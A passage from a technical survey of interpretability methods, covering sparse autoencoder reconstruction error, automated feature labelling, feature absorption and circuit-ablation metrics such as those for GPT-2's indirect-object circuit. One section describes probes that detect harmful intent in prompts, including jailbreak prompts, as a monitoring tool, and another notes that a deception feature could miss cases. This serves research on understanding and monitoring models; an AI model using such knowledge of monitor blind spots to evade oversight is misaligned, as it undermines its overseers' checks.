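The linear map predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation accounting for 70 to 95 per cent of its variation. Engels and colleagues had not expected the errors to be so predictable. They checked whether the linear map was only correcting SAEs' known tendency to make reconstructions too short, and found that it did more than that. They interpret this as evidence that SAEs mostly fail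 to learn some large linear subspaces, meaning whole sets of directions in the activations.

A linearly predictable error can still be important and unexplained. In the example with coordinates 10a and 0.5b, the explanation that captures only a leaves an error of (0, 0.5b). A linear map can predict this error perfectly by copying the second coordinate, but the error accounts for 80 per cent of the variance of the next layer's output. The map has no features to label, so it restores the missing numbers without showing what they represent.

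Nonlinear error can arise in the same example. Suppose an SAE gains a feature for positive values of b but has none for negative values. Its error is zero when b is positive and 0.5b when b is negative. If b follows a normal distribution, the best linear prediction accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance of this error, and the other 27 per cent is nonlinear. The SAE's own thresholds can therefore produce nonlinear error, so finding such error doesn't prove that the network represents something in a nonlinear way.

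The most important finding for the graded view is that, in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear FVU roughly constant. This held across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size, as long as the number of active features was about the same. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Large and small SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same tokens. If the trend in the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries of this kind will explain more of the activations without removing the nonlinear error.

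They then checked whether the two parts differ in kind. New SAEs trained on each part left an FVU of 0.59 for the nonlinear error and 0.54 for the linear error. Features from the nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower than those from the linear error on an automated test of whether a description predicts when a feature activates. Both results fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn, but the differences are small.

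Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search that chose the coefficients for each activation. This reduced total FVU by 3 to 5 per cent and hardly changed the nonlinear part. They had more success predicting the nonlinear error from the outputs of other SAEs. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted about half of it, though partly because the error is defined using that reconstruction. SAEs on earlier components predicted only 6 to 10 per cent of the total error, so someone tracing how features influence one another would still need error nodes for most of the error.

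Finally, to test how each part of the error affects the model's predictions, they added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so adding back a part that made up half the error would restore about half the lost performance. The linear part perhaps restored slightly more than its size would predict.

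This somewhat supports the graded view. In the two-coordinate example, a tiny part of the activation decides most of the output. If real errors were like that, we might expect a small part of the error to cause most of the damage, but splitting the error this way revealed no such concentration. However, the error was split into only two parts and the loss was averaged over ordinary text, so a small set of directions that matters only in rare situations would not show up.

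### Probes as a test for lost information

Prediction loss measures how much the residue matters for ordinary text, while probes can test whether an SAE has lost a particular kind of information. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. If a probe can predict the property from the raw activations but not from what the SAE preserves, the SAE has lost information about it.

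In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this for detecting harmful intent, meaning whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on different datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected SAE features to have an advantage here, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

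Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, but clearly worse on the new datasets. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The most informative comparison for studying what the SAE failed to reconstruct was between a linear probe on its reconstruction, x̂, and a probe on the raw activations. The probe on x̂ could use every dimension, so it wasn't restricted to a limited number of features, but it still did significantly worse when the data changed. Smith and colleagues concluded that the SAEs were probably discarding information relevant to harmful intent. The team gave SAE research lower priority partly because of these results.

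Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a much broader comparison, with 113 classification tasks. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and another was to tell whether one sentence followed logically from another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

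The comparison simulated choosing a method for practical use. For each task, it selected the standard method that did best on validation data and measured that method on separate test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly reduced average performance. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when many labels were wrong. They often did worse than a simple linear probe when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly but did not activate at all on the French translation of the phrase.

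SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token, while the standard methods still used only the last token. When they had a standard probe combine information from the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

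They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs had better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but any improvement in probing was too small to be statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. This is a problem for measuring degrees of transparency by variance explained, which can rise without making an SAE noticeably more useful for finding a given property.

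However, a sparse probe can fail even if the SAE has lost no information. A reader of the post objected that an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every feature, might do badly on the same test. The model may not represent "this headline was on the front page" as a feature. A probe on raw activations could predict the answer by combining hundreds of weak clues, while a probe limited to 16 features could not. The objection applies less to DeepMind's probe on the full reconstruction, so that result is better evidence of lost information, though it covers only one property.

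Even that result doesn't show that the model uses the lost information, because only an intervention can show that. Probes can show that the residue contains something useful to someone monitoring the model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe draws on a mixture of many concepts.

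### Combinations of features

The error may have a structure that SAEs cannot express. Claflin recently proposed that networks encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy with "birthday" but anxiety with "diagnosis". An SAE adds up separate contributions from each feature, so it has no term for an effect that depends on two features together.

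To test the idea, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model, and added a second network that predicts the SAE's error from its active features. One part of this network adds up a contribution from each feature, and the other multiplies features together in pairs. Training the SAE and the second network together lowered the reconstruction error by 41.3 per cent compared with the SAE alone, and roughly halved the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

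These improvements are large but weak evidence for the hypothesis, because nearly all of them came from the part that only adds up features. In an earlier version, where Claflin trained the SAE first, that part accounted for 95.5 per cent of the correction. In the joint version, it reduced KL divergence by 50.9 per cent on its own, compared with 51.9 per cent for both parts together. An SAE's decoder already computes a weighted sum of features, so if both networks use the same active features, the SAE could make that part's correction by changing its feature directions. Claflin acknowledges that some of the gain may come from combinations that a much larger SAE could learn.

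When used alone, the multiplying part reduced KL divergence by 8.6 per cent. Claflin also found a feature of the second network whose effect on formal and emotional wording was not simply additive. The statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.027), and the feature was the most responsive of 7,500. Claflin searched for the texts that most activated such features and mostly found words like "that" and closing brackets. The method may therefore turn some of the reconstruction error into features that nobody can label. The results also come from one layer of one small model.

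### Block-sparse featurizers

SAEs may also leave errors because single directions are the wrong units. Some properties vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve in an image. As the curve rotates, the activation might move around a circle, which needs two dimensions. Suppose the activation is (cos θ, sin θ) for a curve at angle θ, all angles are equally common, and an SAE may use only one feature at a time. The SAE leaves 18 per cent of the variance unexplained with four evenly spaced directions, 5 per cent with eight, and 0.25 per cent with 36. The error shrinks only because the SAE splits one property among more features.

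Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, deal with this by grouping directions into blocks. The team is from Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research. In their block-sparse featurizers, a block g has several directions, which form the rows of a matrix D_g, and a list of coefficients z_g. The reconstruction adds up the blocks:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

The ideal objective is then

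½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

An ordinary SAE penalizes each active direction. Here the penalty applies to each active block, and the coefficients inside a block can vary freely. The simplest version keeps the k blocks whose coefficient vectors z_g are longest and sets the rest to zero. A single block with two directions would reconstruct the circle exactly.

Fel and colleagues found a similar case in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had identified neurons, and later SAE features, that each responded to curves within a narrow range of orientations, whereas a single block covered every orientation. On artificial data, the block-sparse featurizers also recovered known features much more accurately than an SAE did.

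Reconstruction error could not show whether blocks are better in a real network, because it fell whenever the team added more blocks, made them larger, or allowed more of them to be active. The team therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to record an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for specifying which blocks are active, their coefficients, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. A method that reduces the error by adding complexity therefore increases other parts of the total.

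Blocks save the most bits in specifying what is active. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE with the same capacity would have to specify 40 of 4,000 directions, which takes about 319 bits. On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested. The best blocks had two to four dimensions, and blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

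To decide how much error to allow, Fel and colleagues measured how much of the variance different tasks require. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave the result to classifiers they had already trained. Recognising and outlining objects remained almost as accurate as with the original activations until R², the share of variance preserved, fell to about 0.8. Estimating depth required an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy. The acceptable error therefore depended on the task, which supports the purpose-relative view.

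These thresholds may not apply to a featurizer's errors. Rounding changes all of an activation slightly, while a featurizer may omit a few directions entirely. The explanation in the two-coordinate example has an R² of 0.9975, far above either threshold, but still misses most of what the next layer computes. A safer test would give the classifiers the reconstructions, as DeepMind did with its probes for harmful intent.

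Low reconstruction error may also not produce the blocks that people want. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) starts with the simplest of Goodfire's designs and adds a second training stage that uses information about where objects are in an image. A researcher who guides a featurizer towards familiar objects has another reason to check that its blocks match the network's own features.

Michael Byun of Goodfire told TechTalks, in *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability*, that the work probably shouldn't change anyone's opinion of how safe current models are, but he thought it should make people more optimistic about understanding and controlling them. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language or video, where features may depend on order in time or form hierarchies. Their results on images therefore don't show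 whether broken-up curves account for much of the error that Engels and colleagues measured in language models.

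## Measuring how many features have a reliable label

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still contain thousands of features that nobody can describe. Researchers therefore also measure how many features have a reliable label. The number depends heavily on what the label has to get right.

### How a feature gets a label

A person can label a feature by reading texts that activate it and looking for what they have in common. SAEs often have tens of thousands of features or more, so researchers usually leave this to a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second model 40 excerpts that activated it, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description.

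To score the description, they gave it to a language model along with new excerpts. In a detection test, the model has to pick out the excerpts that activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model has to judge whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, the model has to predict the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. People also rated 81 labels, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

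A label with a high score may still predict activation poorly in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts, but a typical feature is active in fewer than one excerpt in 10,000. Suppose a label matches 90 per cent of the activating excerpts and 5 per cent of the others. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 92.5 per cent. In a million ordinary excerpts, of which 100 activate the feature, it would match 90 of those 100 and about 50,000 others.

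### What a label can get right

Suppose a feature labelled "Austria" is active on 100 excerpts in some collection, and 95 of them mention Austria. The label is then right for 95 per cent of the excerpts that activate the feature. But if 1,000 excerpts in the collection mention Austria, the feature is active on only 9.5 per cent of them. Perhaps it responds only to Austrian skiing. The label fits what activates the feature, but we can't use it to predict when the feature will be active.

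A label can also be too narrow. If a feature is active on every mention of a dog but is labeled "poodles", the label leaves out most of what the feature responds to. A test that looks only at excerpts fitting the label would still give the label a perfect score, because all of those excerpts activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proves more generally that such a score stays the same when true cases are missing.

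The examples used to generate a label affect which mistake is more likely. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, the labels were specific but missed many weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad.

Neither kind of accuracy shows what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, though no simple description fits the texts that activate it. They also scored descriptions of the effects of intervening on a feature. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, so some features that seem meaningless may have an effect that is easy to describe. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining a description of the inputs with one of the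 outputs worked best for predicting both.

### The share of features with good labels

The first large attempt at automatic labelling was on single neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues) checked the labels and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the labels named.

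SAE features score much better than neurons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that were common enough to study and still activated when the excerpts were shortened. Of these, 1,347, or 65 per cent, had a label score of at least 0.9. The share for the whole sample could be from 13 to 93 per cent, depending on how many of the excluded features would have reached that score.

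Tian and colleagues then tested whether features activate on all the texts they should. They asked a language model to write ten new texts similar to those that activated a feature, without showing it the label, and counted how many activated the feature. Of the 1,347 features with high label scores, 82 (about 6 per cent) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new texts seem to have been similar enough to the real examples, because people who did not know where each text came from judged 79 per cent of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent for other real examples. The share of features that miss at least half of the texts may be higher among those that Tian and colleagues excluded, because their filter may have favoured simple features.

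Other recent figures measure different things. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) looked at features that had failed to activate on some sentence. It rated 92 per cent of their labels as at least partly describing the texts that activated the feature most strongly, but a label that fitted those texts did not reliably describe the feature's behaviour on others. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 cases in which a model's description of a feature scored zero because it did not match the automatic label. Poor labels caused 43.5 per cent of these failures, and the model's own mistakes caused 27 per cent. This was a sample of failures, so the share of poor labels overall is probably lower.

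These percentages also depend on who does the scoring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices about the labelling procedure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that when language models both write and evaluate the labels, their errors may go undetected. They built a tool that lets experts check some features by hand and uses those judgements to classify the rest. The tool distinguishes features with no coherent pattern from features whose pattern the label missed. Both kinds get low scores, but a better label would help only the second.

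### Random networks

If a high label rate shows that people understand what a network has learned, the rate should be low for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

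In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models'. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in large ones. A control experiment showed that the scoring method doesn't rate all features highly. Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with fresh random noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

A likely explanation is that the text has structure that random weights preserve. A random model still receives the same list of numbers whenever the word "cat" appears, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on "cat", and the label will be accurate. The random models' features tended to activate on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, which suggests that they represented something more abstract, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

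This result makes the label rate a poor measure of structural transparency. Even a correct label can describe the input text without explaining anything the network learned to do with it. A random network provides a useful baseline, but subtracting its label rate from the trained network's would not give the share of learned features. Training could leave the rate unchanged by replacing simple features with abstract ones that are just as easy to label. Heap and colleagues argue that average label scores cannot establish that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but they do not rule it out.

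### Dense features

A low label rate can be misleading too, because a feature without an obvious meaning may still have a function. Some SAE features are dense, meaning here that they activate on more than 10 per cent of tokens. The texts that activate these features often have little in common, and researchers had wondered whether the features were artefacts of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of the dense features from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. This SAE learned far fewer dense features than one trained after they removed the directions of the same number of other features, so the dense features seem to reflect something in the model itself.

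Sun and colleagues then found functions for some of the dense features. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. About 20 per cent of the dense features at layer 25 raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others affect how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The researchers identified this last function by removing the feature's direction and measuring the change in the output. Reading the texts that activate such a feature would reveal very little about what it does.

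Some dense features may not have a fixed meaning. One pair of features seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one feature of such a pair and had a language model judge which feature's examples the resulting text matched. For the pairs that responded best, the judge's answer was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same context, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other contexts. A single label for such a feature would be wrong most of the time, even though someone could describe its role in each text.

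Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures. An unlabelled feature may therefore be important, meaningless or something in between, but it lowers the label rate by the same amount in each case.

Counting each feature once also ignores how much it contributes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that in the median SAE, 3.3 per cent of the features account for half of the total activation strength, so labels could in principle cover 96.7 per cent of the features but only half of the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. The full SAE explained 99.7 per cent of the variance at the position where the model gives its answer, but the 15 features the study had interpreted explained only 30.7 per cent.

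### Feature absorption

A feature with a good label can still fail to activate on some of the cases the label describes. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one cause, which they call feature absorption. It occurs when everything with one property also has another, as every instance of the word *short* also starts with S.

Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short". On the word "short", the activation is u + v. An SAE could learn one feature for u and one for v, and both would be active on this word. It could also learn one feature for u and one for u + v. The second feature then reconstructs the activation alone, and the "starts with S" feature stays inactive. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but training penalises active features, so it favours the second solution, which uses one instead of two.

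Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example. One property was present 25 per cent of the time, and a second was present 5 per cent of the time, always with the first. Separate features for the two would give an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active features. Absorption reduces this to 0.25, because only one feature is active when both properties are present. The SAE learned the absorbing solution, so the feature for the first property was inactive in a fifth of the cases where that property was present. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered both correctly.

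The same thing happens in real language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and activated on most such words, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from its direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

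"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It probably underestimates how often absorption occurs, because it counted a case only if the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect.

Absorption leaves something unexplained in the part of the network that researchers think they have explained. In the example with u and v, the SAE leaves no reconstruction error, the model loses no performance, and both features have labels, so none of the three kinds of residue is present. But someone who relies on the "starts with S" feature will wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the first letter of "short". Similarly, a feature for deception could miss a kind of deception that has its own feature. This further supports the threshold view, because checking the unexplained residue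 would again not be enough.

However, absorption does not destroy the information, which remains in the direction of another feature, and researchers can sometimes measure how much a feature misses. Chanin and colleagues could do this because they knew the first letter of every word and could train a probe to find it. Nobody has such a complete list of correct answers for deception. Tian and colleagues used a method that does not need one, but it depends on a language model to write suitable texts. They found that features in larger dictionaries missed more of these texts on average in seven SAE designs. Making a dictionary larger can therefore reduce the reconstruction error while making the labels less reliable.

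## Removal experiments that test whether a circuit is complete

Labels and reconstructions don't show which parts of a network produce its output, so researchers also test circuits by ablation, or removing parts of the network. If a circuit carries out a task, the model should still be able to do it with everything else removed. It is much harder to show that nothing outside the circuit can also do the task.

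### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes what has become the most studied circuit in a language model. It examines how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The team measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

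The circuit consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Attention heads are components that move information between token positions.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Notice at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and pass on the position of the first |
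| Induction | 4 | Do the same, using the record left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little normally, but replace the name movers if those are missing |

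Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a sentence about three unrelated people, and looked for paths where the replacement changed the logit difference a lot.

The explanation covers only attention heads. Each layer of GPT-2 small also has a block of neurons called an MLP, and the team left the MLPs in place when they tested the circuit. When all the MLPs after the first layer were removed from the full model, its logit difference fell to −1.1, so the wrong name scored higher than the right one. The MLPs' contribution is therefore also unexplained, but the circuit's scores don't reflect this gap.

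### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next, and deletes the information about which name it should be. They also tried setting outputs to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average.

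Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. F(C) is the score after removing every head outside the circuit. Faithfulness compares it with the score of the intact model:

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

The circuit therefore achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A circuit could pass this test even if the model has a second mechanism for the same task. The completeness test looks for such a mechanism in four steps:

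1. Choose a subset K of the heads in the circuit.
2. Remove K from the circuit, with everything outside the circuit already gone, and measure F(C∖K).
3. Remove only K from the full model, and measure F(M∖K).
4. Compare the results. The incompleteness score is |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|.

Suppose a model's main head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 3 only when the main head is missing. A circuit containing just the main head is perfectly faithful, because the circuit and the model both score 3. If we remove the main head from both, the circuit falls to 0 while the model stays at 3. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3, so something outside the circuit must be able to do the task.

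A circuit is complete only if the score is small for every subset K of its heads. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The circuit seemed complete when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximise the score, it reached as high as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

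Finally, minimality checks that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For every head v there should be some subset K of the other heads for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The subset is there because of redundancy. In the example with two heads, removing the backup from a circuit that contains both changes nothing, which makes it look useless. If we remove the main head first, removing the backup then lowers the score from 3 to 0. In the real circuit, every head passed a threshold of 1 per cent of the model's logit difference, but some only just. Removing one of the backup heads lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

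### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers from the model to check that they hadn't missed any similar heads. They expected performance to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they traced the paths to the output again, other heads were doing much of the copying. They picked the eight with the largest effect, four of which behaved much like ordinary name movers. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one now increased it.

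The team suggested, but did not test, that this might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them.

Ordinary runs reveal little about what the backup heads can do, and including them can even make a circuit look less faithful. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better, but removing random subsets of heads or whole classes of them showed that it was less complete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes the general point that when components are redundant, a small circuit can explain the whole effect and still miss some contributing components.

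How much completeness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Mentioning only the name movers may be enough to explain why the model wrote "Mary" in an ordinary run. But it would mislead someone who wanted to stop the model from doing the task, because deleting the name movers would hardly make a difference. Safety researchers who want to remove a dangerous ability face the same problem, so they need completeness more than someone explaining a single output does.

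The incomplete account still led to a correct prediction. If the model picks the right name by discarding the one that appears twice, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the text, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Mentioning John a third time instead lowered the figure to 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

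### Causal scrubbing

Removing everything outside a circuit tests which components matter, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those components do. Also in 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a stricter test. If a hypothesis about what a component does is correct, some activations should be interchangeable, so researchers can swap them and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

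*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. To test this, we could run the model on 8 but replace the component's activation with the one it has on 14. If the component passes on only whether the input is even, the output should not change. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can be replaced with activations from any input.

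Wang and colleagues had used a similar idea on the S-inhibition heads. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same positions. If the heads passed on only the position of the first "John", the logit difference would have stayed at 3.55. It fell to 2.45, so the heads must also pass on something about the name itself. Removing the heads could not have shown this, because it would have deleted both kinds of information.

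Causal scrubbing summarises its result as a percentage of loss recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss when researchers shuffle the correct answers among the inputs, so that the model's outputs are unrelated to the answers. L_random sets the zero point, which therefore differs from the one used for sparse autoencoders, which comes from ablation.

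This zero point makes scores look better than they should. Suppose a task has two equally common answers, and a model always gives the right one a probability of 95 per cent, for a loss of 0.05. With shuffled answers, it gives the wrong one 95 per cent half the time, and its loss is 1.52. If the swaps made the model give each answer 50 per cent every time, its loss would be 0.69. It would still have recovered (1.52 − 0.69)/(1.52 − 0.05), or 56 per cent, although its outputs would carry no information about the right answer. The average loss can also stay the same when the swaps improve some predictions and damage others, so it is safer to compare the outputs as well.

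In its full form, causal scrubbing treats every path through the network separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because it is often impractical.

### How the score changes with the ablation method

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same removal method. The studies differed in whether they removed whole components or single connections, what they replaced the missing signals with, and whether they did this at every token or only at some.

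Miller and colleagues retested existing circuits to see how much these choices matter. Wang and colleagues had described the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. The score fell when they used activations from one other sentence instead of average activations, and also when they removed heads at every token.

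Another of the circuits recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Replacing every activation in the model with an average gives an accuracy of about 33 per cent, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport gives zero, because the replacements point to the wrong answer. The circuit's own accuracy also fell to zero with this second method, though it was much higher with averages. This does not refute the circuit's discoverers, who were looking for the place where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have found the whole mechanism.

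Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. In the indirect-object sentences, replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Neither method is wrong, but the two percentages measure different things.

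A circuit's score also depends on how researchers average the results. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.1. Both average 2.05, so the circuit scores 100 per cent even though it is wrong on both prompts. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,100 per cent, which average 588 per cent. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent for the indirect-object circuit, and they wrote that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

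Scores above 100 per cent are possible because some components work against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out does the task better than the full model. When Wang and colleagues removed one of the two negative heads from their circuit, it scored 3.13 or 3.27, depending on which head they removed. When they removed both, it scored 4.07, which is 114 per cent of the full model's 3.56. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 348 per cent. As the researchers added features, its score moved towards 100 per cent, but not steadily.

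A score near 100 per cent can therefore also come from omissions that cancel out, like the 4 and −4 in the earlier three-component example.

Faithfulness can rank circuits wrongly even when they are the same size and the method is the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automatic methods, checking which circuit gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

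They also made altered versions of known circuits, including one that completes a date range with a later year. Ranking pairs of these altered circuits by faithfulness gave the wrong order in 4.4 per cent of cases when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues think this is because ablation feeds unusual inputs to the remaining components, and some circuits happen to work better than others on such inputs. Restoring some of the normal signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings that they had selected, which supports this explanation.

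Their way of deciding which circuit is better also relies on an ablated model, so it might favour circuits that are less affected by that particular ablation. It counts matching answers, while their main faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions, and a circuit can be better on one measure and worse on the other. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the large effect of changing the ablation agrees with what Miller and colleagues found.

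### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

One response is to make everyone use the same procedure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed a set of models, tasks and replacement inputs. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The tasks are indirect-object sentences, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

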